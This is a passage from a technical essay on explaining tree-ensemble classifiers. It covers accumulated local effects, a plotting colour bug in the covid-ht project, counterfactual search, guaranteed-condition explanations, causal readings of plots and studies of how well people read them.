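$$F_{\text{cond}}(x_1) = E\left[F(X_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1\right]$$

Friedman rejected this conditional average, but the weighted traversal in scikit-learn sometimes produces a version of it by accident. In the three-model example, the conditional average for all three models is −2 for $x_1$ up to 5 and 2 above 5. This describes the data correctly, but it gives model B an edge at $x_1 = 5$ even though model B never uses $x_1$.

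Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how conditional averages mix the effects of correlated features. If the score is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the two features are nearly equal, the conditional average along $x_1$ is close to $x_1 + x_1^2$. The average along $x_2$ is nearly the same curve, so the plots can't show which feature contributes the linear term and which contributes the squared term.

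Mixing can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, and the conditional version of SHAP still assigned credit to it because it is correlated with features the model used. An auditor could use this to check whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

Giles Hooker proposed a different solution in 2007, which Hooker and Mentch summarise. It splits the model into a function $f_1$ of the plotted feature and a function $f_{-1}$ of all the others, and chooses the pair that minimises

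$$\int \left(F(x) - f_1(x_1) - f_{-1}(x_{-1})\right)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the data. Empty regions get no weight, so the model's behaviour there has no influence. But the method needs an estimate of $p(x)$, which is unreliable with many features, and it has to find both functions together. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, it has no unique answer, since $f_1$ and $f_{-1}$ can share the step at 5 in any proportion.

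### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own proposal, accumulated local effects (ALE), keeps each row close to its real values and still separates the features. It averages small changes in the score instead of the score itself:

1. Divide the plotted feature's range into $K$ bins with about equal numbers of rows. The bin edges are $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. For each row in a bin, move only the plotted feature to the bin's lower edge and then to its upper edge, and take the difference between the two scores.
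3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

In symbols, with $n_k$ rows in bin $k$ and $k(x)$ the bin that contains $x$,

$$\hat F_{\text{ALE}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bin } k} \left[F\left(z_k,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right) - F\left(z_{k-1},\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

The last step subtracts a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero. Associations between features cancel out because both scores in each difference use the same row's values for the other features.

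In the three-model example, the rows in a bin from $x_1 = 4.9$ to $x_1 = 5.1$ have $x_2$ close to 5. Moving $x_1$ across the bin changes the score by 4 in model A, 0 in model B and 2 in model C, so ALE distinguishes the models without evaluating points in the far corners. But it still evaluates points such as $x_1 = 5.1$ and $x_2 = 4.95$, which never occur in the data, and the difference between the models comes entirely from those points. ALE describes the model's behaviour close to the data, so it doesn't show which feature matters in the real world either.

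Apley tested ALE on 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$. He fitted a tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence on $x_1$ was far too high at low values, because the average included predictions from a corner with no data, where the tree predicted too high. The ALE curves were close to the true line for $x_1$ and the true parabola for $x_2$. ALE also takes little computation, with two model evaluations per row for one feature and four for a pair, regardless of the number of bins.

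Extrapolation doesn't always matter, though. Apley also fitted 6,000 boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The partial dependence plots were almost identical to the ALE plots. The plot for age and working hours took 35 minutes with partial dependence and 15 seconds with ALE.

### Where accumulated effects fail

ALE is hard to use for masks because centring removes the overall level of the score, and that level is needed to find where the score crosses the cutoff. Adding the mean score back gives a curve that can be compared with the cutoff, but each step of the curve is calculated from different rows, so the curve may not match the score of any case or group.

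Interactions between correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$ and both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Apley derives an ALE curve of $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ for $x_1$. The mean score is $\rho$, so adding it back gives $\rho x_1^2$. When $\rho$ is positive, this is never below 0, so a mask along $x_1$ would have no edge. Yet in every slice along $x_1$ the decision changes at 0, unless $x_2$ is exactly 0. The partial dependence is 0 everywhere, so it doesn't show this change either. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because nobody should interpret single-feature effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

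The same thing happens with trained models. In *Model Interpretation*, Liu and colleagues fitted a neural network to an outcome of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ plus noise, with a correlation of −0.985 between the features. The ALE curves were quadratic, although the outcome is a straight line in either feature when the other is fixed. The partial dependence curves should have been straight but were slightly bent, which they attribute to extrapolation.

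Plotting both features shows the interaction but brings back the empty regions. In a two-feature ALE plot, Apley's method fills each cell that contains no rows with the value from the nearest occupied cell. He marks these cells with black rectangles, and a mask built from ALE would need similar marks. The interaction plot also leaves out the two main effects, so a mask has to use the total score instead. In the census example, the interaction term for 75-year-olds falls by 0.5 as working hours rise from 35 to 80, but their total score rises by about 0.6.

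Like a partial dependence curve, an ALE curve can be flat because rising and falling effects cancel. *RHALE* (2023) addresses this by adding a measure of how much the local effects vary around their average.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

ALE is still the standard recommendation for correlated features, for example in the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026). The most useful recent test is by Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026). They simulated an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ plus noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, and repeated each experiment 30 times. The table shows the mean squared error of the centred curve for $x_1$ from a tuned XGBoost model, computed on the 20% of the data they held out from training.

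| Method | 1,250 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.301 | 0.180 |
| ALE | 0.047 | 0.005 |

Using eight times as much data reduced ALE's error by almost 90%, but reduced the error of partial dependence by only 40%. Most of the remaining error in partial dependence was bias. Extrapolation would produce this pattern, because extra cases from the same distribution rarely fall in the empty corners.

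ALE was sometimes less accurate than partial dependence. With 1,250 cases and a deliberately overfitted XGBoost model, the error for $x_2$ was 0.60 with ALE and 0.39 with partial dependence. The held-out fifth had 250 rows for about 100 bins, so each bin's average used only two or three rows, and some bins may have been empty. Heiß and colleagues found that using the training data instead is safe and often better, because they have more rows. For a smooth additive model with pairwise interactions, which matched the true function, the error for $x_1$ was 0.009 with partial dependence and 0.015 with ALE. This agrees with Hooker and Mentch's finding that correlation does little harm when a model extrapolates correctly.

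*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) treats all these methods as different choices of where to run the model. Partial dependence can run it anywhere in a feature's range, while ALE never moves a row by more than the width of its bin. The paper's method, A2D2E, places a small cube around each row, runs the model at every corner, and estimates the slope from all the results. The paper reports that A2D2E beats ALE and its variants, most clearly when features are highly correlated. But a cube in $p$ dimensions has $2^p$ corners, so a model with 42 features would need about 4.4 trillion evaluations per row. The method also estimates the effect of only one feature at a time, so it can't produce a two-feature mask.

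### Moving correlated features together

An analyst can change correlated features together instead of separating them. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) plots a model's output along principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In the three-model example, the first component is the diagonal, and along it all three models change from negative to positive at the same point. The plot stays where the data are and doesn't depend on which of the two features the model used.

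Brenning's case study uses a random forest to detect rock glaciers in the Andes from 46 features. Forty of them describe image texture, and many of these are nearly duplicates. A typical texture feature had a correlation of 0.92 with the feature most similar to it. The first two components of the texture features account for 72% of their variance, so two plots can replace most of the 40. A specialist can interpret the first component as the overall strength of striped patterns in the image.

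When a mask is drawn over components, its edges no longer correspond to thresholds on any recorded feature. In a mask over two components, each split threshold becomes a slanted line across the plane, so the regions are no longer rectangles and the exact grid from the split thresholds no longer works. Components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so a plane of two components can still have regions without data.

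## Reading a mask to explain one decision

A patient or loan applicant who gets an unwelcome prediction may ask what would have changed it. A slice mask through that person's own values shows which changes to the two plotted features would have done so, as long as the colours are right. The reader finds the person on the plot, looks for the nearest patch of the other colour, and reads off the change that leads there. The developer of covid-ht, a tool that checks routine blood counts for signs of COVID-19, found that this method didn't work, probably because of a default setting in the plotting library.

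### The covid-ht question

Matemática A3K (2021), in *[ANN] The covid-ht project* noted that many people in places such as Peru couldn't get a specific COVID-19 test, and cited a doctor who says that a blood count can reveal an ongoing viral infection. The project responded to the shortage with software meant to help health professionals make the same inference. For each patient, the software drew every two-feature slice through the patient's values and marked those values with green lines. The developer called these plots "conditional decision functions".

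On 31 October the developer wrote to the scikit-learn mailing list (2021) about a problem that was holding up the first release. The classifier was scikit-learn's histogram-based gradient booster, and the plots showed blue and red regions as expected. Moving one value into a region of the other colour while keeping the other values fixed should have switched the prediction, but it didn't. One reply asked whether the question was "better suited for office hours", which were live chat sessions about contributing to the library, according to other messages on the list that month.

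### Two test scripts

Eight days later, in *Decision Function graphing* (math-a3k, 2021), the developer published a short script that reproduces the problem. It simulates 99 patients with five blood measurements: red cells, white cells, platelets, lymphocytes and neutrophils. Each patient has a 60% chance of being positive. Platelets separate the classes best, with a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 10 in positive patients, against 242 and 20 in negative ones. Lymphocytes have a mean of 8 in both groups but vary four times as much in the negative one. The script trains the booster with its default settings, takes a test patient with the values 3, 3, 150, 0.5 and 0.5, and draws all ten planes.

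A second script, math-a3k (2021), in *Conditional Decision Function Graphing*, last changed in December, simulates exactly 60 positive and 40 negative patients from the same distributions and renames the features x1 to x5. It draws each plane twice, once coloured by score and once by predicted class. Comments in the two scripts record what the developer expected after changing one value, and what the model returned:

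| Script | Change to the test patient | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | white cells from 3 to 4 | red | red |
| First | red cells from 3 to 4 | red | blue |
| Second | x3 (platelets) from 150 to 250 | blue | blue |
| Second | x4 (lymphocytes) from 0.5 to 22 | blue | red |

Before the last change, the developer had looked up x4 = 22 in the four planes that show x4. Three were blue there and one was red.

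### Planes through one case must agree

Correctly drawn planes can't conflict in this way. Let $r$ be the test patient, and let $r'$ be the same patient with feature $j$ changed to the value $v$. The plane over features $j$ and $k$ fixes every other feature at the patient's value, so its point at $x_j = v$ and $x_k = r_k$ is $r'$. This is true for any choice of $k$, so with five features, all four planes that show feature $j$ contain $r'$. The model gives $r'$ one score, so all four planes should show the colour of the prediction for $r'$ at that point.

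The rule applies only to that point. In a comment at the end of the second script, the developer writes that "all graphs with x4 should be red at 22", which would apply the rule to the whole row. But in the plane over x1 and x4, the row at x4 = 22 contains patients with every possible value of x1, and some of them may get a different prediction. Only the point where the row crosses the green line for x1 represents the changed patient. Reading the whole row instead of that point could by itself cause some confusion.

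The unchanged patient lies on all ten planes, so the colour where the green lines cross should be identical in every panel. If it isn't, something is wrong with the drawing.

The project's documentation, covid-ht's *Graphing*, offers a different explanation, that the classifier uses all the variables together and its result may depend on interactions "which may not be reflected in the planes". That is a fair warning about reading several planes at once, but it can't explain the failed tests. Each test changed a single feature, and a slice fully accounts for that feature's interactions with the fixed ones because it runs the real model with the fixed values in place.

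### Colours scaled separately in each panel

The code suggests a simpler cause, in how Matplotlib, the plotting library, turns scores into colours. The grids look right, since each one copies the patient's values into the columns that the plane doesn't show. This diagnosis comes from reading the scripts, which set no random seed, so the developer's exact plots can't be reproduced.

Both scripts pass the scores to the function `contourf` with a colour map but without levels or colour limits. The reference page from Matplotlib describes what happens then. The function chooses "nice" contour levels from the range of the data, and scales the colours to those levels. Each panel is a separate call with its own data, so each gets its own scale. If a panel's levels run from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, a score $F$ has the position

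$$u = \frac{F - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

on the colour map, which is blue below 0.5 and red above it. The colour therefore changes halfway between the panel's lowest and highest levels, and that halfway point need not be a score of 0. A tutorial from the German Climate Computing Centre, DKRZ's *Python*, shows the same effect on a map with limits of −2 and 10, where a value of zero comes out blue instead of white.

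Suppose the patient with x4 = 22 has a score of 1, so the prediction is positive. The numbers below are invented but follow the way the script generates its data.

| Plane | Range of scores | Where blue turns to red | Position of a score of 1 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x4, with platelets fixed at 150 | 0.5 to 4 | 2.25 | 0.14 | blue |
| x3 (platelets) and x4 | −4 to 4 | 0 | 0.63 | red |

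Every point in the first plane is positive, and the blue patch marks only the least positive ones. Moving the patient into the blue patch therefore leaves the prediction positive, although a reader would expect it to change.

This would also explain why three planes were blue and one was red. A platelet count of 150 is lower than in almost any simulated patient, which pushes the score towards positive. Three of the four planes with x4 keep platelets at 150, so most of their scores should be high, and a positive score can fall in the blue half. The fourth plane varies the platelets and so includes strongly negative scores, which bring the halfway point close to 0. This plane is probably the red one, although the script doesn't record which plane was red. The successful test in the second script is also consistent with this explanation, because it changed the platelets, and all four planes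 that show platelets should have scores on both sides of 0.

The developer also noted that the scores seemed inconsistent with the predicted classes. In a two-class booster, the predicted class is given by the sign of the score, so any apparent disagreement must come from the plot. Automatic colours can also mislead when plotting the predicted class. If every point in a panel has the same class, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are equal before any adjustment, and the colour no longer identifies the class.

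A reversed colour map would be another obvious explanation, but it would swap the colours in every panel, so it couldn't produce a three-to-one split.

### Two lesser suspects

Contour plots also blur jumps by interpolating between grid points. Vincent (2021), in *Interpolation method of python matplotlib contourf*, quotes the developer Ian Thomas as saying that all of Matplotlib's contour functions interpolate linearly along the edges of the grid. Linear interpolation is also the default in ContourPy, a library for calculating contours, according to its *z interpolation* page. ContourPy's *Limitations* page shows a single grid cell with a value of 0 at one corner and 1 at the other three. The contour for 0.1 crosses the cell's edges a tenth of the way from the corner with 0, wherever the model's jump is.

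In covid-ht's scripts, though, the blur is too narrow to matter much. The first script limits red cell counts to between 2 and 8 and puts 500 grid points along the axis, so neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart. Blurring could make the test at a red cell count of 4 wrong only if an edge lay within that distance of 4.

The test values may also be part of the problem, because several lie outside most of the data. In the second script, an x4 of 22 is 14 standard deviations above the mean for positive patients and 3.5 above the mean for negative ones, so there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 100 simulated patients has a value that high. The script also leaves a margin at each end of the axes, equal to a twentieth of the data's range on the horizontal axis and a third on the vertical one. In a typical run, 22 just fits on the vertical axis, but the one plane with x4 on the horizontal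 axis ends at about 17.5, so it doesn't contain the changed patient.

Extrapolation makes the prediction unreliable, but it can't cause a mismatch between a plane and the prediction, because both come from the same model. It probably does explain why the comments put the original test patient in the blue region in the first script and the red region in the second. The patient's low platelets resemble those of positive patients, while lymphocytes as low as 0.5 occur almost only in negative ones. Which feature affects the prediction more may depend on which patients the simulation draws.

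### Fixing the colours

The repair is to give every panel the same colour limits, centred on the cutoff, and to draw filled cells instead of contours. If `panels` holds the grids of scores for all the planes, two lines are enough:

```python
limit = max(abs(Z - cutoff).max() for Z in panels)
ax.pcolormesh(xx, yy, Z, cmap="RdBu_r", vmin=cutoff - limit, vmax=cutoff + limit)
```

The first line runs once, and the second runs for each panel with its own `Z`. Blue then always means a score below the cutoff and red a score above it, and the same shade means the same score in every panel. In the example, the score of 1 would have a position of 0.63 in both planes because the largest score in either direction is 4.

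Matplotlib's *Colormap normalization* describes two built-in alternatives. `CenteredNorm` puts a chosen value at the centre of the colour map and gives the strongest colour to the point farthest from it. This assigns blue and red correctly, but readers still can't compare shades between panels if each panel has its own norm with automatic limits. `TwoSlopeNorm` allows a different scale on each side of the centre. It suits probabilities with a cutoff of, say, 0.2, where the range above the cutoff is much wider than the range below, but it makes a difference of 0.1 look larger on the lower side.

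Filled cells can also show the exact grid described earlier. As Matplotlib's *pcolormesh grids and shading* explains, `pcolormesh` accepts the corners of the cells separately from their values, so the corners can be the model's split thresholds. A two-colour mask should have its colour limits fixed at the two class codes so that a panel with only one class still gets the right colour.

A copy of a Matplotlib gallery page, daobook's *Contourf demo*, calls automatic levels "usually not such a good idea". The scikit-learn list also had a case before covid-ht's in which the colours were wrong but the classifier was fine. Raschka (2016), in *Problems with plotting decision regions*, reported regions that looked wrong whenever there were more than four classes. Jake VanderPlas replied that the plots came out correctly with a continuous colour map in place of a list of separate colours, and suspected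 a bug in Matplotlib. It's therefore worth printing the model's predictions for a few points and comparing them with the plotted colours before looking for a deeper explanation.

### Planes that go out of date

Even when the colours are correct, some planes stop being valid when a patient's features change. If feature $j$ changes, the planes that show it remain valid, because the patient only moves to a new position on them. Every other plane was drawn for the old value of $j$ and must be redrawn. That is six of the ten planes with five features, and 820 of the 861 with 42 features. If a second feature changes too, only the plane that shows both remains valid.

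In the three-tree model, combining changes from different planes can lead a reader to the wrong prediction. A case with $x_1 = 5$ and with $x_2$ and $x_3$ both low has a score of 1.5, so it is positive. Raising $x_1$ to 7 lowers the score to −0.5, and so does raising $x_3$ above 5, but making both changes returns it to 1.5. Only the plane over $x_1$ and $x_3$ shows this. A reader who sees the first change on the plane over $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second on the plane over $x_2$ and $x_3$, would expect a case with both changes to be even more clearly negative.

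The documentation for covid-ht suggests that a health worker can use the planes to see which of a patient's variables are in line with the positive group, which are not, and what values would have brought those into line. This is sound for any two variables that share a plane. For three or more, someone has to enter the new values and run the model.

### When three features must change

Some decisions can't be explained by any plane. Suppose the score starts at −2.5 and three features each add 1 when they are high. A case with all three low is negative. Raising two features gives −0.5, which is still negative, and raising all three gives 0.5. A plane varies only two features, so every plane through this case has a single colour, and a reader may wrongly conclude that no change to the features could have changed the decision.

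This problem involves no interaction, so a warning about interactions, like the one in covid-ht's documentation, doesn't cover it. Colouring by score with fixed limits helps, because the planes become paler towards the corner where two features are high. But colouring doesn't help if the model's score is instead 1 when all three features are high and −1 otherwise, because each plane is then a single colour.

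If every plane has a single colour and the planes cover the full range of every feature, they prove that no change to one or two features would have altered the decision. To look for changes to three features, a reader can move the reference point and redraw the planes. In the additive example, raising the first feature and redrawing gives a plane over the other two with a positive corner. With 42 features there are 11,480 possible triples, so searching them all by eye is impractical.

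### Searching for a different decision

Counterfactual search hands this job to an algorithm. It looks for the smallest change that gives the other decision:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x') > 0$$

for a case $x$ that the model refused, where $d$ measures the size of the change. Common methods for neural networks follow the slope of the score, but a tree ensemble's score is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so there is no slope to follow. An algorithm can instead use the split thresholds, because only crossing a threshold can change anything.

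Trying every combination is practical only when few features change. If each of 42 features has 71 thresholds, as estimated earlier for a model with 100 trees, there are about 3,000 ways to change one feature, 4.3 million ways to change two, and 4.1 billion ways to change three. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good general solvers exist. The solver can rule out most combinations without trying them, and can prove that its answer is the closest one. It puts no limit on how many features change, so it can also find changes that involve three or more.

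The answer depends heavily on how $d$ weights the features. The lender's applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 needs to reduce the debt to just below 10 or raise the income to 50. If a thousand dollars of debt counts the same as a thousand dollars of income, reducing the debt is the smaller change. If the debt were 20 instead, the two changes would be about equally large, and a slight difference in the weights would determine which one the lender reports. The mask shows both options, so the applicant can judge which is easier.

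A counterfactual also tends to lie very close to the decision boundary. In the model where each thousand dollars of income adds 0.1 to the score, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 40,000 dollars, where the predicted probability of repayment is only 0.51. The applicant could reach that income and still be refused after the lender retrains the model. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 raises the target to 45,000 dollars and makes the advice safer. The closest change may also lead to a combination of values that no real person has. Parmentier and Vidal's method can add a constraint against this using an isolation forest, a set of trees that detects unusual cases.

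### Conditions that guarantee the decision

A formal explanation consists of a few of the case's properties that are enough to keep the decision the same, whatever happens to its other features. *Tree-Specific Explanations*, from the documentation of PyXAI, a Python library by the French computer science laboratory CRIL, defines one kind that is practical for boosted trees. Let $t$ be a set of conditions that the case meets, such as "income above 2,000". In each tree, the algorithm finds the leaves that a case meeting $t$ could reach and takes the lowest and highest leaf values. The lowest values add up to $w_\downarrow(t)$ and the highest to $w_\uparrow(t)$. The output of any case that meets $t$ must lie within these limits. If the limits stay within the chosen interval, and dropping any condition would push a limit outside it, $t$ is an explanation.

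CRIL's example is a model of three trees that predicts how much money a lender can grant. An applicant who earns 2,200 dollars a month, is self-employed and is married gets a prediction of 2,000. A single condition, an income above 2,000, explains why the amount stays between 1,500 and 2,500. With that income, the lowest possible total is 1,500 − 100 + 250 = 1,650, for an unemployed applicant. CRIL gives 2,100 as the highest total, but in the trees that its code defines, an employed applicant earning over 3,000 gets 1,750 + 250 + 500 = 2,500. The explanation still holds because this is exactly the upper limit.

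For a two-class classifier, the interval is everything on one side of the cutoff. The lender's applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12 has a score of 0.3, which means "grant". Under the single condition "income at least 50", the first tree contributes 0.6 and the second at least 0.1. Adding the constant of −0.4 gives a score of at least 0.3, so this applicant would get the loan whatever their debt.

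The method is fast because it handles each tree separately, but it can miss guarantees that hold for the whole model. In the three-tree model, every case with high $x_2$ and low $x_3$ is positive, with a score of at least 0.5. The method can't confirm this because the trees' separate minimums are −1, −1 and 0.5, which add up to −1.5. No case can reach this total, since the first tree has its minimum when $x_1$ is at most 4 and the second when $x_1$ is above 6. For a case with $x_1 = 5$, the method would instead return "$x_1$ above 4 and $x_2$ above 3", which also guarantees a score of at least 0.5. Both conditions correctly explain the decision, so neither is the only explanation.

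According to CRIL, explanations that allow for such conflicts, called sufficient reasons, are much harder to compute. Even the fast version uses a greedy algorithm, which by default runs 50 times and keeps the smallest set of conditions it finds. There can also be many possible conditions, as in the same documentation's house-price model, which has 100 trees and 1,696 different tests.

The three kinds of explanation complement each other:

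| Method | Features that may change | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Slice mask | the two plotted ones | the decision at every point of one plane |
| Counterfactual search | any number | one nearby case with the other decision |
| Guaranteed conditions | all that the conditions leave free | a region where the decision stays the same |

Counterfactual search is the best place to start when explaining a decision that matters to someone. A slice mask over the features it changes can then show whether the suggested point lies in a broad region or a thin stripe where the model's decision is different. If the search changes three features, the mask should plot two of them and hold the third at its new value.

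### When an edge supports a causal claim

So far, "would have changed the decision" has meant the model's decision, but people easily take it to mean that changing the feature would change the real-world outcome. In covid-ht, the blood counts are consequences of the infection. Raising a patient's platelet count from 150 to 250 in the second test script turned the prediction negative, but a platelet transfusion wouldn't cure the infection.

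Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, work out when a plot of the model does support a causal claim. Their starting point is that partial dependence has the same form as the back-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference for the effect of an intervention. With $x_S$ for the plotted features and $x_C$ for the others, it is

$$E\left[Y \mid do(x_S)\right] = \int E\left[Y \mid x_S, x_C\right] \, dP(x_C)$$

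The left side is the average outcome if someone sets $x_S$ for everybody, and the right side averages the expected outcome over the population's values of $x_C$. If a model predicts $E[Y \mid x_S, x_C]$ well, its partial dependence estimates the right side. The formula is valid if the other features account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome, and none of them is a consequence of the plotted feature. The analyst can't confirm either condition from the data and needs outside knowledge, usually drawn as a causal diagram.

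Suppose a lender wants to know whether a higher income would make people repay. Financial discipline might raise both income and repayment. If no feature in the model captures discipline, the edge's position along income partly reflects it. Higher income may also lead people to reduce their debts. If debt is held fixed, the mask leaves out income's effect through debt, and the edge may be too far to the right.

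For a classifier, $E[Y]$ is the probability of the positive class. A causal reading therefore needs an averaged mask based on accurate probabilities rather than scores or votes. It also needs real cases near the mask's edge, because the data can't support an estimate in empty regions. A slice through one patient is harder to defend because, even under these conditions, it describes the average effect among people who share that patient's recorded values, and the patient may differ from them in unrecorded ways.

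The conditions are easiest to meet in a trial that assigns treatment at random, because nothing can then be a common cause of treatment and outcome. Even then, only the effect of the treatment can be interpreted causally. In Goldstein and colleagues' depression example, the model predicted that married patients do better with therapy and unmarried patients do better with a drug. If so, a doctor might use marital status to choose a treatment, but getting married wouldn't necessarily make therapy work better.

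### How well people read these plots

Experiments with related plots suggest that readers need help interpreting them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools and surveyed another 197. One tool drew the separate feature curves of an explainable boosting machine, and the other plotted SHAP values. Although the participants worked with such models professionally, they tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The bicycle rental study described earlier suggests that readers also need help with heatmaps of two features.

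Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested counterfactual explanations by asking 127 lay volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. The volunteers predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations ("if") than with none, but no more accurately than with causal ones ("because"). They nevertheless found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about continuous quantities, which is discouraging for masks, whose axes are usually continuous.

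None of these experiments used slice masks, so the evidence is indirect, but it supports stating the main finding in words beside the picture, for example "with everything else unchanged, the prediction becomes negative at a platelet count of 230". A colour key should give the cutoff and the class on each side of it. Readers can check the statement or the key by entering the changed values into the model.
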